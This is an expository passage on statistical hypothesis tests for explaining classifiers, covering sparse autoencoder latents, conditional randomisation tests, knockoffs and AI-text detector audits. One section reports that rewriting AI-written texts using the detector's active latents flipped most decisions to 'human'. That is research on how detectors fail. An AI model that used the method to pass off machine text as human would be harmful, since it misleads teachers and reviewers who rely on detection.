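The income entry on a loan application means the same thing for every applicant, but a given pixel in an image or word in a text may not have a fixed meaning. Suppose a classifier sorts images of 200 by 200 pixels, each showing one white line on a black background, into vertical and horizontal lines. The line can be anywhere in the image. Any given pixel is white in one out of 200 vertical images, when the line runs through its column, and in one out of 200 horizontal images, when the line runs through its row. A test of that pixel will therefore find no real difference between the classes, even with a million images, although people can easily tell the classes apart by looking.

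Testing pixels makes sense when researchers have aligned the images, as they do with brain scans, because each pixel then shows roughly the same spot in every brain. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel may show an ear in one image and the sky in another.

A single word means more than a single pixel, but its meaning depends on the words around it. A study of speeches in the US Congress found that the phrase "oil companies" was typical of Democrats. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* that this finding doesn't show whether the speakers were praising or attacking the companies.

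An analyst therefore needs features she can compare across texts or images. She can count words, measure properties she chose herself, or use features a neural network learned.

### Counting words

The simplest method ignores each word's position and context. The analyst records which texts contain each word, groups the texts by predicted class and runs a chi-squared test for each word. The words with the highest scores then describe the class. The analyst should count texts rather than occurrences, because a word that appears once in a text is likely to appear there again.

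*Towards Integration of Statistical Hypothesis Tests into Deep Neural Networks* built such lists in 2019 to train a network rather than to explain one. It scored every word for every class with a chi-squared test or ANOVA, using the recorded classes of the training texts, and kept the top 50 or 100 words as a "class description". The network received these descriptions alongside each text. On a hate speech data set, descriptions of 100 words worked better when the words were chosen with chi-squared than with ANOVA. Lists of 150 words brought no significant improvement, and lists of 200 or 300 made the results worse, partly because longer lists shared more words across classes.

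The list for business news has "oil", "stocks" and "profit", but also "quickinfo" and "target", which probably come from web links left in stock-market reports. The word "dig" is on the lists for both sports and world news, perhaps because the software replaced numbers with it. A classifier may well rely on "quickinfo" even though people wouldn't use it to describe business news, so an analyst should not remove it from the list.

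To explain a classifier, an analyst would build the lists from its predicted classes instead, but a phrase such as "oil companies" would be just as ambiguous.

### Properties the analyst chooses

The analyst can instead list properties that might matter and measure each one in every text or image, using a program, human raters or a language model. She then tests them in the same way as income or home ownership. Georgiou's comparison of essays used such properties, including the share of nouns. The ultrasound study measured how circular each tumour was, wherever it appeared in the image. For the images of lines, the analyst could count the white pixels in each column and take the highest count, which is 200 for every vertical line and 1 for every horizontal one.

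The results are easy to understand, because she knows what each property means before she tests it. But the tests can't reveal a difference that she didn't think of measuring. Software can lengthen her list. A program called gram2vec, for example, measures more than 930 properties of a text, including its punctuation, parts of speech and emojis. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares a logistic regression on these properties with a neural network that detects AI-written text. On texts similar to the training data, the network had an AUC of 0.998 and the regression had 0.819. Part of the gap may arise because the regression can only add the properties up, but the network very likely also uses cues that are not on the list.

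The speeches in Congress show the same limit. A list of 300 phrases that researchers had already identified as typical of one party predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. When Movva and colleagues added 33 concepts found with a sparse autoencoder, the AUC rose to 0.74. One concept the method found was "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", which removes the ambiguity of the phrase "oil companies" on its own.

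Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results in other uses. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues reconcile these results with the successes by arguing that autoencoders are most useful for listing concepts that nobody has thought of yet. Other methods may work better when an analyst already knows which concept she wants to measure.

### Features learned by a network

A neural network converts a text or an image into long lists of numbers, its activations. A single number in such a list seldom has a clear meaning, because the network uses it for several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list in a more readable form:

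z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

h is the list of activations and z is the list of latents, which is usually much longer. The function σ sets most latents to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest. The second line computes ĥ, which approximates the activations using the few latents that remain. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. Since only a few latents can be active at once, each one often comes to represent something recognisable, such as a legal citation or an expression of surprise.

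To compare classes, the analyst runs every text or image through the network and the autoencoder. If the network processes a text word by word, she can take each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. For an image, she can take the highest value at any position, so that an object's location doesn't matter. She then has one number per latent for every instance and can run a t-test on each latent, as in the study of GPT-2 Small in the first section. The latents have no names, so she also has to find out what each significant one represents.

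Movva and colleagues developed a method for this. They trained an autoencoder with roughly a thousand latents on text embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model produces to represent a text's meaning. They then used a lasso regression to pick 20 latents that together predicted an outcome, rather than testing latents one at a time. For each of the 20, a language model compared texts in which the latent was strongly active with texts in which it was inactive, and wrote three candidate descriptions of the difference. The team kept the description that matched the latent best.

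They then checked the descriptions on held-out texts. Another language model judged whether each text fitted each description, and a regression tested whether these judgements predicted the outcome, with a Bonferroni correction for the 20 descriptions. They did this for clicks on news headlines, star ratings of restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in Congress. Of the 60 descriptions in total, 45 were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. The regression is a stricter check than testing each description separately, because it holds the other 19 fixed, so a description that merely repeats another adds nothing.

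The effects were modest, though. For headlines, the 15 significant descriptions had individual AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mentioning surprise or shock brought more clicks and asking the reader a question brought fewer, but neither is much help in predicting how a particular headline will do.

### When a description is close enough

The analyst tests the latent but reports its description, so she needs to know how far the two can differ. Movva and colleagues measure a feature's strength by its separation score S, the average outcome among texts that have the feature minus the average among those that don't, ignoring the sign. Home ownership in the loan table has a separation score of 0.18, because the classifier approved 59% of owners and 41% of non-owners. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they prove that

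|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m is how often the latent is active when the text fits the description, or how often the text fits the description when the latent is active, whichever is lower. The denominator q is the share of texts in which the latent is inactive, or the share that don't fit the description, whichever is lower.

Suppose a latent with a separation score of 0.30 is active in 10% of texts, and its description also fits 10% of texts. If m is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the description must have a score of at least 0.19. If m is 0.6, the right-hand side is about 0.44, so the formula allows the description a score of zero. Even when a latent is highly significant, a poor description of it may therefore have little to do with the outcome.

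An accurate description can also be useless. One competing method found that restaurant reviews with low ratings expressed disappointment with the dining experience. That description predicts the rating very well because it merely restates it. Movva and colleagues' descriptions were more specific and included food poisoning and aggressive staff.

Several later papers extend the approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines latents with tests designed for large numbers of features. The latents come from an autoencoder trained on other texts, so the analyst's data cannot influence which features exist. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for other variables that the researcher names. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents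 to list differences between language models' answers, such as how often they offer further help.

### The classifier's own latents

Movva and colleagues wanted to learn about headlines, reviews and speeches, so they used recorded outcomes and latents from a separate embedding model. An analyst could run the same steps with a classifier's decisions in place of the outcomes. She would learn what the texts in each predicted class have in common, but not what the classifier computes.

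Suppose a detector flags every text that contains a double colon and uses no other feature. If AI-written texts tend to contain double colons and also to be polite, the embedding model's latent for politeness will differ between flagged and unflagged texts. Politeness is a proxy feature here, like years at address for the loan classifier. The detector computes nothing about politeness, but only an analysis of its own activations could show this.

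Dugan and colleagues did analyse a detector's own activations. They further trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to separate human-written from AI-written text, then adapted existing autoencoders to the activations at four of its layers. A language model read 10 texts to describe each of the autoencoders' latents, then used only that description to predict how strongly the latent was active in each of 50 more texts. The team kept the latents for which the predicted and actual rankings of the texts had a correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a logistic regression on them to make the final decision.

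For comparison, they built the same kind of classifier from the latents of the original Gemma, which nobody had trained to detect anything. These are the AUCs with the filter on descriptions:

| Classifier | Texts similar to the training data | Texts from a different test set |
|---|---|---|
| Neural detector | 0.998 | 0.856 |
| Latents of the detector | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| Latents of the original Gemma, with adapted autoencoders | 0.969 | 0.953 |
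| Latents of the original Gemma, with unchanged autoencoders | 0.952 | 0.882 |

The classifier built from the detector's latents had the same strengths and weaknesses as the detector. The classifiers built from the original Gemma's latents did better on the unfamiliar texts, so they must often have been right where the detector was wrong. They may be better for catching AI-written text, but their latents are a poor guide to why the detector flagged a particular essay.

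The latents that mattered most were often very specific. In an experiment with academic peer reviews, the team counted the reviews in which each latent was active:

| Description of the latent | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headers | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | 78,205 | 10,209 |
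| "See" as an instruction to look elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |

A chi-squared test on any of these rows would give an extremely small p-value, but the counts show that the double colons almost never occur in human reviews, while thousands of human reviewers write "thorough". The counts use the true classes, which the classifiers predicted almost perfectly on this data set. Dugan and colleagues suspect that such high accuracy comes from quirks of the data set. A list of latents lets an auditor decide whether a formatting habit should count as evidence against a student or a reviewer.

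### Does removing the feature change the decision?

A significant latent shows that the network's activations contain some information, but not that the decision depends on it. For example, the detector probably still has latents for French verbs from its original training, whether or not they affect its output. To test for dependence, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time, then compared the change in the classifier's score with the change they expected from the corresponding latent's contribution.

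On the peer reviews, the expected and observed changes for the detector's filtered latents had a correlation of 0.80 and agreed in sign for 99% of latents. On the more varied texts, the correlation was 0.62 and the signs agreed for 73%. The rewriting also changed other latents, which may explain some of the disagreement.

They also tried removing many features at once. When they asked the language model to make AI-written texts sound more human, at most 8.7% of the decisions changed to "human". When they gave it a list of the active latents and had it repeat the process three times, 60% to 100% changed. The lists therefore contain much of what these classifiers rely on.

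The experiments changed the decisions of the logistic regression that Dugan and colleagues had built from the latents, not those of the original neural detector, which may weigh the same latents differently. Many descriptions of the latents are also too broad. In an informal check of a sample, about half matched their latents almost perfectly, while the other half fitted cases in which the latent was inactive. If a latent responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and the texts never contain "Tom" anywhere else, the description will probably mention only "Tom", which is too broad but still passes the check.

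### The latents that survive a stricter test

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, and many will differ between two classes by chance or because they are correlated with a latent that matters. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a method called knockoffs to find latents that add information the others don't. The method compares each latent with an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other latents but no connection to the class.

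The latents came from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the classes were the sentiment labels of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar tested the 512 latents that were most active on average, out of the layer's 32,768. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of them passed, about a quarter. Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations, and that simpler analyses will mostly produce false positives.

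The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A latent can fail the test because the evidence was too weak or because another latent contains the same information. If two latents both respond to "great" and "wonderful", each will differ between positive and negative reviews, but each may add little information once the other is known. Enkhbayar also did not run ordinary tests on the same latents, so nobody knows how many of the 383 rejected ones would have been significant.

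Even the figure of 129 is uncertain. The copies were drawn from a normal distribution, but the latents are far from normal. One of the ten strongest was zero in about 95% of the sentences, which a normally distributed copy cannot imitate. The 10% guarantee holds only if the copies imitate the latents well. The copies are also random, and Enkhbayar reports only one draw. Finally, the study used true classes and a general language model, so its results concern where information about sentiment is found, not how a classifier makes decisions.

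### A second autoencoder learns different latents

A latent that passes every test may still be missing from the next autoencoder someone trains. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction. Autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents, while those trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

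A latent can have a convincing description and still not reappear in another autoencoder. One autoencoder had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy, but the latent's counterpart in the second autoencoder was unrelated.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent had, on average, a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. (Their autoencoders had half as many latents as those for Pythia-160M, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller autoencoders.) Most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing stable latents damaged the network's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

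The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the space of possible activations, so they were not pure noise. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Their maps would agree, but only the first surveyor would have recorded distances north.

So a significant difference in an unstable latent may be real, even though that latent would disappear from the table if the autoencoder were retrained. The analyst can train several autoencoders and report only the latents that recur, or compare the means of all the unstable latents at once. Instability may affect the results for the AI-text detectors, because several of their strongest latents respond to punctuation, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents tend to respond to fragments of words, capital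 letters and punctuation. It would be worth checking whether the detectors' punctuation latents reappear in a second set of autoencoders.

### Randomised networks as the null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, so regions of the salmon's brain appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. For example, autoencoders can find features with plausible descriptions in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

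Correcting for many tests is not enough here, because activations may really differ between classes even in a network with random weights. Positive film reviews contain "great" more often than negative ones do. A random network still converts "great" and "dull" into different numbers, so its activations will differ between the two classes. A t-test that detects this correctly rejects the null hypothesis of no difference. But the difference was already present in the words, so the test gives no evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment.

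The paper therefore proposes a different null hypothesis, that the result is no stronger than the same analysis would give for a randomised network. The analyst builds B networks with the same architecture and random weights, repeats the whole analysis on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks with a result at least as strong) / (B + 1)

Suppose a researcher finds 300 latents that differ significantly between positive and negative reviews in the trained network. She randomises the weights 20 times, trains a new autoencoder each time, and finds at least 300 significant latents in six of the 20 networks. The p-value is 7/21, or about 0.33. If she had kept the trained network and shuffled the class labels instead, she would almost never have found 300 significant latents. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations are related to the classes at all, while randomising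 the weights tests whether training strengthened that relation. She compares counts because individual latents in the trained network have no counterparts in the random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tried the test on BERT, an older language model. For each layer, it trained a simple linear classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations, and did the same for 100 randomised copies of BERT. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none passed the test, because none did significantly better than the randomised copies. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In another model, the last layers passed when the task was to predict the location of places from their names.

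A classifier can depend on a feature that fails the test. The detector that flags double colons relies on them completely, but they can fail because a random network's activations would also differ between texts with and without them. The paper gives a similar warning about the BERT layers that failed on parts of speech. Those layers do contain the information, but much of it was already available from the words themselves.

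To answer other questions, the analyst can compare the network with a copy in which only some layers are randomised, or with a version from early in its training. For a detector built from an existing language model, a natural choice is the model before its extra training. The original Gemma's latents already separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.95, so an analyst who finds a significant latent in the detector should check for the same difference in the original Gemma before attributing it to the detector's training.

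## Which tests take the other features or the model itself into account?

Years at address is significant in the loan example because it is correlated with income. An analyst who suspects this can check whether, among applicants with similar incomes, the approved ones have lived at their addresses longer. An association that remains among instances with the same values of the other features is called a conditional association. A t-test or chi-squared test ignores the other features, so it detects only a marginal association.

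Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that a feature can have only a marginal association with the class, as a proxy can, or only a conditional one, as a feature in an exclusive-or rule can. They add that no single importance score can measure both. A doctor with a dozen blood markers would need one test to find which of them are related to a disease, and a different test to find whether she can stop measuring one because the rest contain the same information.

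### Comparing like with like

The simplest way to hold a feature fixed is to divide the data into groups, called strata, and compare the classes within each. The best-known example comes from the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted a much larger share of the men who applied for graduate study than of the women. These are the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
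|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

A chi-squared test on the totals gives a statistic of 92 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. But women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Most of the women applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

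The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines the six departments without pooling their applicants. For each department, the analyst calculates how many men she would expect among those admitted if sex made no difference. In department A, that is 825 × 601/933, or about 531, so the real figure of 512 is 19 too low. She then adds up the differences and compares the total with what chance would produce:

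χ² = (Σ(a − E))² / ΣV

Here a is the number of men a department admitted, and E and V are the mean and variance a would have if the department had picked the same number of people at random from its applicants. The differences a − E add up to −15.4 and the variances to 154.7, so chi-squared is 1.52. With one degree of freedom, the p-value is 0.22.

Differences in opposite directions cancel in this total, so the analyst should also look at each stratum. A chi-squared test on department A alone shows a difference in favour of women, with a p-value of about 0.00003. Woolf's test, which checks whether the odds ratio is the same in every stratum, gives a p-value of 0.003 for the six departments.

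The choice of strata also determines what the result means. Separating applicants by department shows whether departments favoured men among their own applicants, but not why women applied where they did or why the departments they chose had so few places for their applicants.

For the loan classifier, the analyst would use income bands as strata. Only the band around the threshold of zero provides information, because every other band contains only approved or only refused applicants. If that band runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the approved applicants in it still earn more than the refused ones, and have lived at their addresses 0.15 standard deviations longer, compared with the original 0.48. Narrowing the band to ±0.1 reduces the gap to 0.03, but only 8% of applicants remain. Holding more features fixed is harder, since ten features with three bands each give 59,049 strata, most of them empty.

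### Redrawing one feature

The conditional randomisation test, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues introduced, avoids strata. Its null hypothesis is that a feature provides no further information about the class once the other features are known. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. She estimates how the feature is distributed given the other features.
2. She calculates a statistic on the real data, such as the difference between the class means.
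3. For every instance, she replaces the feature with a random draw from the estimated distribution, keeping the other features and the class as they are. She recalculates the statistic and repeats this B times.
4. She calculates p = (1 + number of redraws with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the real values are one more draw from the same distribution, so their statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 statistics. The redraws preserve the feature's link with income, which an ordinary permutation test would break by shuffling the feature among all the applicants.

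Among people with the same income, years at address has a mean of 0.3 times that income and a standard deviation of 0.95. Approved applicants have an average income of 0.80 and refused applicants −0.80, so values redrawn from this distribution differ between the two groups by 0.3 × 1.60 = 0.48 on average. The real gap is also 0.48, so about half of the redraws have a larger gap, and the p-value is about 0.5 instead of the t-test's 0.0006.

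The table gives the results for this and three other features, each with 200 instances and 999 redraws:

| Feature | Statistic | Real data | 95% of redraws | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address, loan classifier | Difference in means | 0.48 | 0.22 to 0.74 | about 0.5 |
| Income, loan classifier | Difference in means | 1.60 | −0.12 to 0.41 | 0.001 |
| Billing address, fraud detector | Decisions predicted correctly | 100% | 43% to 57% | 0.001 |
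| Normal level, diagnostic classifier | Decisions predicted correctly | 100% | 70% to 80% | 0.001 |

The fraud detector flags orders whose billing and delivery addresses are in different regions, so a difference in means would again show nothing. The analyst needs a statistic that is sensitive to combinations of features. She has trained a model on other orders to predict the detector's decisions from both addresses, and she uses its accuracy as the statistic. Redrawing the billing address in effect picks its region by coin toss, and the model's accuracy falls to about a half. The same statistic detects the suppressor in the diagnostic classifier, which a t-test missed. The p-values are valid with any statistic, but a poor choice can leave the test with no power.

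*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) uses one network, TabPFN, for both models the test needs. TabPFN has already been trained on a large number of artificial tables, so it can make predictions for a new table without further training. It predicts the outcome from all the features and each feature from the others. The latter predictions give the distribution for the redraws. The statistic is the average log-probability that TabPFN gives to the real outcomes on held-out data.

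In March 2026, Salem reported results for 11 artificial data sets, with 1,000 redraws per feature and five repetitions. The test found every relevant feature every time in eight sets, including both features of an exclusive-or rule. In two sets with more complicated curves and interactions, it found only 60% and 40% of the relevant features.

Five repetitions are too few to show whether the false positive rate is right. In a data set with two closely related features, 10% of the tests on irrelevant features were significant at the 0.05 level, and Salem suspects that TabPFN had modelled the features imperfectly. But with four irrelevant features and five repetitions, 10% is two tests out of 20, and one would be expected by chance.

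### The true class or the classifier's decision?

An analyst can run the test on recorded outcomes or on a classifier's decisions. Suppose that among people with the same income, those who have lived at their addresses longer are more likely to repay. Run on repayment outcomes, the test will detect this relationship if there are enough applicants, which might persuade the lender to add years at address to its classifier. To learn about the classifier the lender already has, the analyst can run the test on its decisions, where it will find no such relationship because the decisions depend only on income.

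A conditional test on a classifier's decisions comes much closer to explaining them than a t-test does. Provided the data contain all the classifier's inputs, a fixed classifier's decisions can have a conditional association with a feature only if the classifier uses that feature. A journalist with a spreadsheet of a bank's decisions often can't be sure it contains all the inputs. If it leaves out income, years at address will probably remain significant whatever else she holds fixed.

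The test is less useful when a model outputs a score instead of a class. Burns, Thomason and Tansey point out in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2020) that a neural network's output changes at least slightly when any input changes. The null hypothesis is then false for every feature, so rejecting it provides no information. The analyst has to test for something stronger, such as whether the feature improves the predictions or has an unusually large effect on a single prediction.

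### Knockoffs

Testing 100 features with 1,000 redraws each takes 100,000 recalculations. Knockoffs, another method from Candès and colleagues, need only one set of artificial copies of the features. The copies keep the features' correlations but add no information about the class. Enkhbayar made similar copies of a language model's latents.

The analyst trains a model on the original features and their copies together, then subtracts each copy's importance from its original's. For a feature that adds nothing, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of differences far below zero therefore estimates the number of false positives, as in Wang and colleagues' method for clusters. The standard method adds one to that number to be safe. If three differences are below −0.2 and 40 are above 0.2, the estimated false discovery rate is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%.

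Because of that extra one, the method has to select at least ten features to reach a false discovery rate of 10%, so it could never show that the loan classifier uses only income.

Knockoffs also depend on a good model of how the features are distributed. In October 2026, Wen, Ren and Zou (2026) proposed a method that doesn't need one in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*. They train a model on four-fifths of the data and split the remaining fifth in half. On one half they measure the model's error with a feature replaced by a constant, and on the other half they measure its error with the real values. For an irrelevant feature, the difference is only noise around zero, so negative differences can again be used to estimate the false positives. They do this for each fifth in turn and average the results. They also make a new split for each feature,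 because otherwise the noise would be nearly the same for all irrelevant features, which would then tend to pass or fail together.

Wen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with a target false discovery rate of 20%. One simulation had 600 instances and 100 features, 20 of them relevant. When the features were dependent and had many extreme values, the false discovery rate was 29.5% for knockoffs and 20.4% for the new method. Both methods found about 77% of the relevant features. The knockoffs came from a normal distribution, which produces too few extreme values to match these features.

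In other simulations, the better method depended on how many features were relevant. With 400 instances and 300 features, 15 of them relevant, the new method found 94% of the relevant features and knockoffs found 27%. With 1,000 instances and 60 relevant features, knockoffs found 96% and the new method found 59%.

### Does the model predict worse without the feature?

Other tests examine one trained model. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) masks one feature in a set of held-out instances by replacing it with a typical value, such as its average in the training data, and records whether the model's error rises for each instance. If the feature doesn't help the model, the error should rise for no more than half of the instances, so the p-value is calculated as it would be for coin tosses. With 1,000 instances, the feature is significant at the 0.05 level if the error rises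 for at least 527 of them. The test needs no retraining and no model of the features.

One experiment applied AICO to a neural network trained on a million artificial instances with 19 features, 12 of which affected the outcome. In ten runs, each with 500,000 test instances, AICO found all 12 every time and never selected the seven irrelevant features. Two tests related to the conditional randomisation test also found all 12. At the 0.05 level, one produced five false positives in 70 tests and the other four, close to the 3.5 expected by chance. Knockoffs drawn from a normal distribution selected irrelevant features 21 times. The comparison puts knockoffs at a disadvantage, though, because with 19 features even one false positive is more than 5% of the selection.

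AICO probably had no false positives because, when a network has learned to rely slightly on an irrelevant feature, masking that feature with its average makes most predictions a little better.

This also shows that AICO tests whether a feature helps the model, not whether the model uses it. The classifier fitted to coin flips uses all ten of its features, but masking one of them makes its predictions worse about as often as better, so AICO would find a feature significant only by chance. AICO can also miss a feature that matters a great deal to a few people. Suppose a lender refuses the 5% of applicants who have very high debts. Replacing debt with its average changes nothing for the other 95%, so the error can't rise for more than half of applicants.

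Burk, Ewald and colleagues (March 2026) present *xplainfi*, an R package that offers several such tests. Their main example has 5,000 instances and four features. The outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. The feature x₂ is a proxy for x₁, with a correlation of 0.8, and x₄ is unrelated to everything else. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and tested it on held-out data.

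Shuffling x₂ increased the forest's squared error by 0.15, compared with 6.67 for x₁ and almost nothing for x₄. The package's conditional test instead replaces each feature with its knockoff. Replacing x₂ this way increased the error by only 0.004, with a p-value of 0.11 after correction for the number of tests. Both results can be right because the forest seems to use x₂ a little as a stand-in for x₁, but x₂ contains no information about the outcome that x₁ lacks.

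A third approach is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the errors. In the same example, this gave x₄, which is pure noise, an adjusted p-value of 2 × 10⁻³³. The likely cause is a default setting of the random forest software. With four features, it tries two randomly chosen ones each time it splits the data, but with three it tries only one. Removing any feature therefore makes the forest worse. The test correctly detected a difference between the two forests, but that difference didn't come from any information in x₄. Burk and colleagues stress that an analyst must decide whether she is studying one trained model, the learning algorithm that produced it, or the population the data came from.

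### Testing a single decision

The tests above apply to averages or majorities. Burns and colleagues adapted the conditional randomisation test to single predictions. Their Interpretability Randomization Test repeatedly redraws one feature (or a group of features) of an instance, given its other features, and runs the model on each altered version. The p-value is the share of outputs at least as high as the original, with one added to both the number of such outputs and the total, as before.

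This test measures whether the feature's value has an unusual effect, not whether the decision depends on that feature. Suppose the loan classifier reports its score, which is just income, for an applicant who has lived at her address for an average length of time. If her income is 2.5, only about 0.4% of the redraws of her income give a higher score, so income is significant. If her income is 1, about 15% do, so income is not significant, even though she was approved only because of it. If the classifier reports only approval or refusal, half of the redraws also lead to approval, so the p-value is about 0.5 however much she earns.

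Redrawing each feature thousands of times is too slow when a large network has to produce each redraw. Burns and colleagues therefore also proposed the One-Shot Feature Test, which uses a single redraw per feature and, like knockoffs, estimates the false positives from the negative differences. To test an image classifier, they used a network to fill in a missing patch of the picture. For film reviews, they masked one word at a time and used BERT to generate a replacement. In 1,000 reviews, the test selected about 4% of the 95,518 words, including "terrible" and "disappointed".

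*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects such tests to Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing a feature after different sets of other features have been revealed. For each set, SHAP-XRT tests whether revealing the feature tends to raise the classifier's output. It gives the unrevealed features random values that fit the revealed ones. If the set contains all the other features, the test is the same as that of Burns and colleagues.

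For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that with many redraws

average p-value ≤ 2(1 − φ)

where φ is the feature's Shapley value. The p-value is for the null hypothesis that revealing the feature makes no difference after any of the sets, and the average is over repetitions of the test.

The result gives a large Shapley value a statistical meaning, but the value has to be very large. To guarantee an average p-value of 0.05 or less, φ must be at least 0.975. An approved applicant's income has a Shapley value of 0.5, for which the formula gives a limit of 1. That tells us nothing, because no p-value can exceed 1. In an example from Teneggi and colleagues, a patient's weight, age, height and blood pressure have values of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, so the formula guarantees nothing about them either. It also doesn't show that they are unimportant, because it sets only an upper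 limit on the average p-value.

### A wrong model of the features

The conditional randomisation test relies on accurate redraws. Suppose the analyst believes years at address has a correlation of 0.1 with income, when the true figure is 0.3. The gap between approved and refused applicants in her redrawn values will then be only 0.16, instead of 0.48. This makes the real gap look too large, and the p-value falls to about 0.01, so the test wrongly selects years at address, which is only a proxy for income. If she keeps the wrong correlation, adding more applicants makes the problem worse, and with 2,000 applicants hardly any redraw would reach the real gap.

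She can reduce the risk by estimating the distribution from as many applicants as possible, including those whose outcomes nobody knows yet. This works well when unlabelled data are plentiful. The distribution is harder to estimate with dozens of features of different kinds. Normal distributions are the simplest choice, but they don't suit categories or skewed values.

### Impossible combinations

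Masking and shuffling don't need such a model, but they can create instances that never occur. For example, if an analyst changes only the recorded sex of a pregnant patient, the classifier receives a record of a pregnant man. Its training data contained no such patients, so its output for this record reveals little about how it treats real people.

In an extreme example from Ewald and colleagues, two features are exact copies of each other, and neither is related to the outcome. The model subtracts one from the other, so on real data its prediction is always zero. Shuffling one feature stops the two from cancelling and raises the average squared error from 1 to 3, so permutation importance rates that feature as important. Redrawing the feature conditional on its copy would return the same value every time, so the error wouldn't change.

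Even careful replacements can be unrealistic. Burns and colleagues replaced a patch of empty sky in a photograph of an airship, and the classifier's probability for "airship" fell from 0.97 to 0.81. Their test selected the patch as important, but they saw that the new sky looked unrealistic. Replacing the airship itself reduced the probability to 0.05. An analyst can see such mistakes in pictures, but an unlikely combination of twenty numbers is much harder to notice.

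Giesecke and colleagues acknowledge that AICO has this problem and suggest choosing the replacement value from instances with similar features. This makes the test more like a conditional one, but the analyst again needs to know which values occur together.

### Features that are nearly copies

Suppose a lender's records contain both gross and net income, and the classifier uses only gross income. When the test redraws a person's gross income given their net income, the new values stay very close to the real one, so few decisions change and the test has little power. It may find neither feature significant, although gross income determines every decision.

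Wen and colleagues give a formula for how much the squared error of a linear model with two normally distributed features increases when the model is retrained without one of them. The increase is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.9, the increase is 19% of what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, and at 0.99 it is 2%.

The simulations show the same loss. Burns and colleagues tested a neural network with the Interpretability Randomization Test, which found 98% of the important features when the features were independent and 72% when they were correlated. For a second model, made of thresholds, the figure fell from 39% to zero. In one of Salem's data sets, which had two features, the outcome was a sine curve of the first feature plus noise, and the second feature was almost a copy of the first. The test missed the first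 feature in all five runs. Salem did find the relevant feature every time in a similar data set with a straight line instead of a curve. However, the formula for that set implies a correlation above 0.99, while the text gives about 0.7, so it is unclear how hard that case was.

In Wen and colleagues' formula, masking a feature (replacing it with a constant) avoids this loss, because the size of the effect depends only on the feature's true weight in the model. But the formula assumes that the learning algorithm has found the true weights. When two features are near copies and data is limited, the algorithm may give much of the weight to the wrong one, and masking would then identify the proxy.

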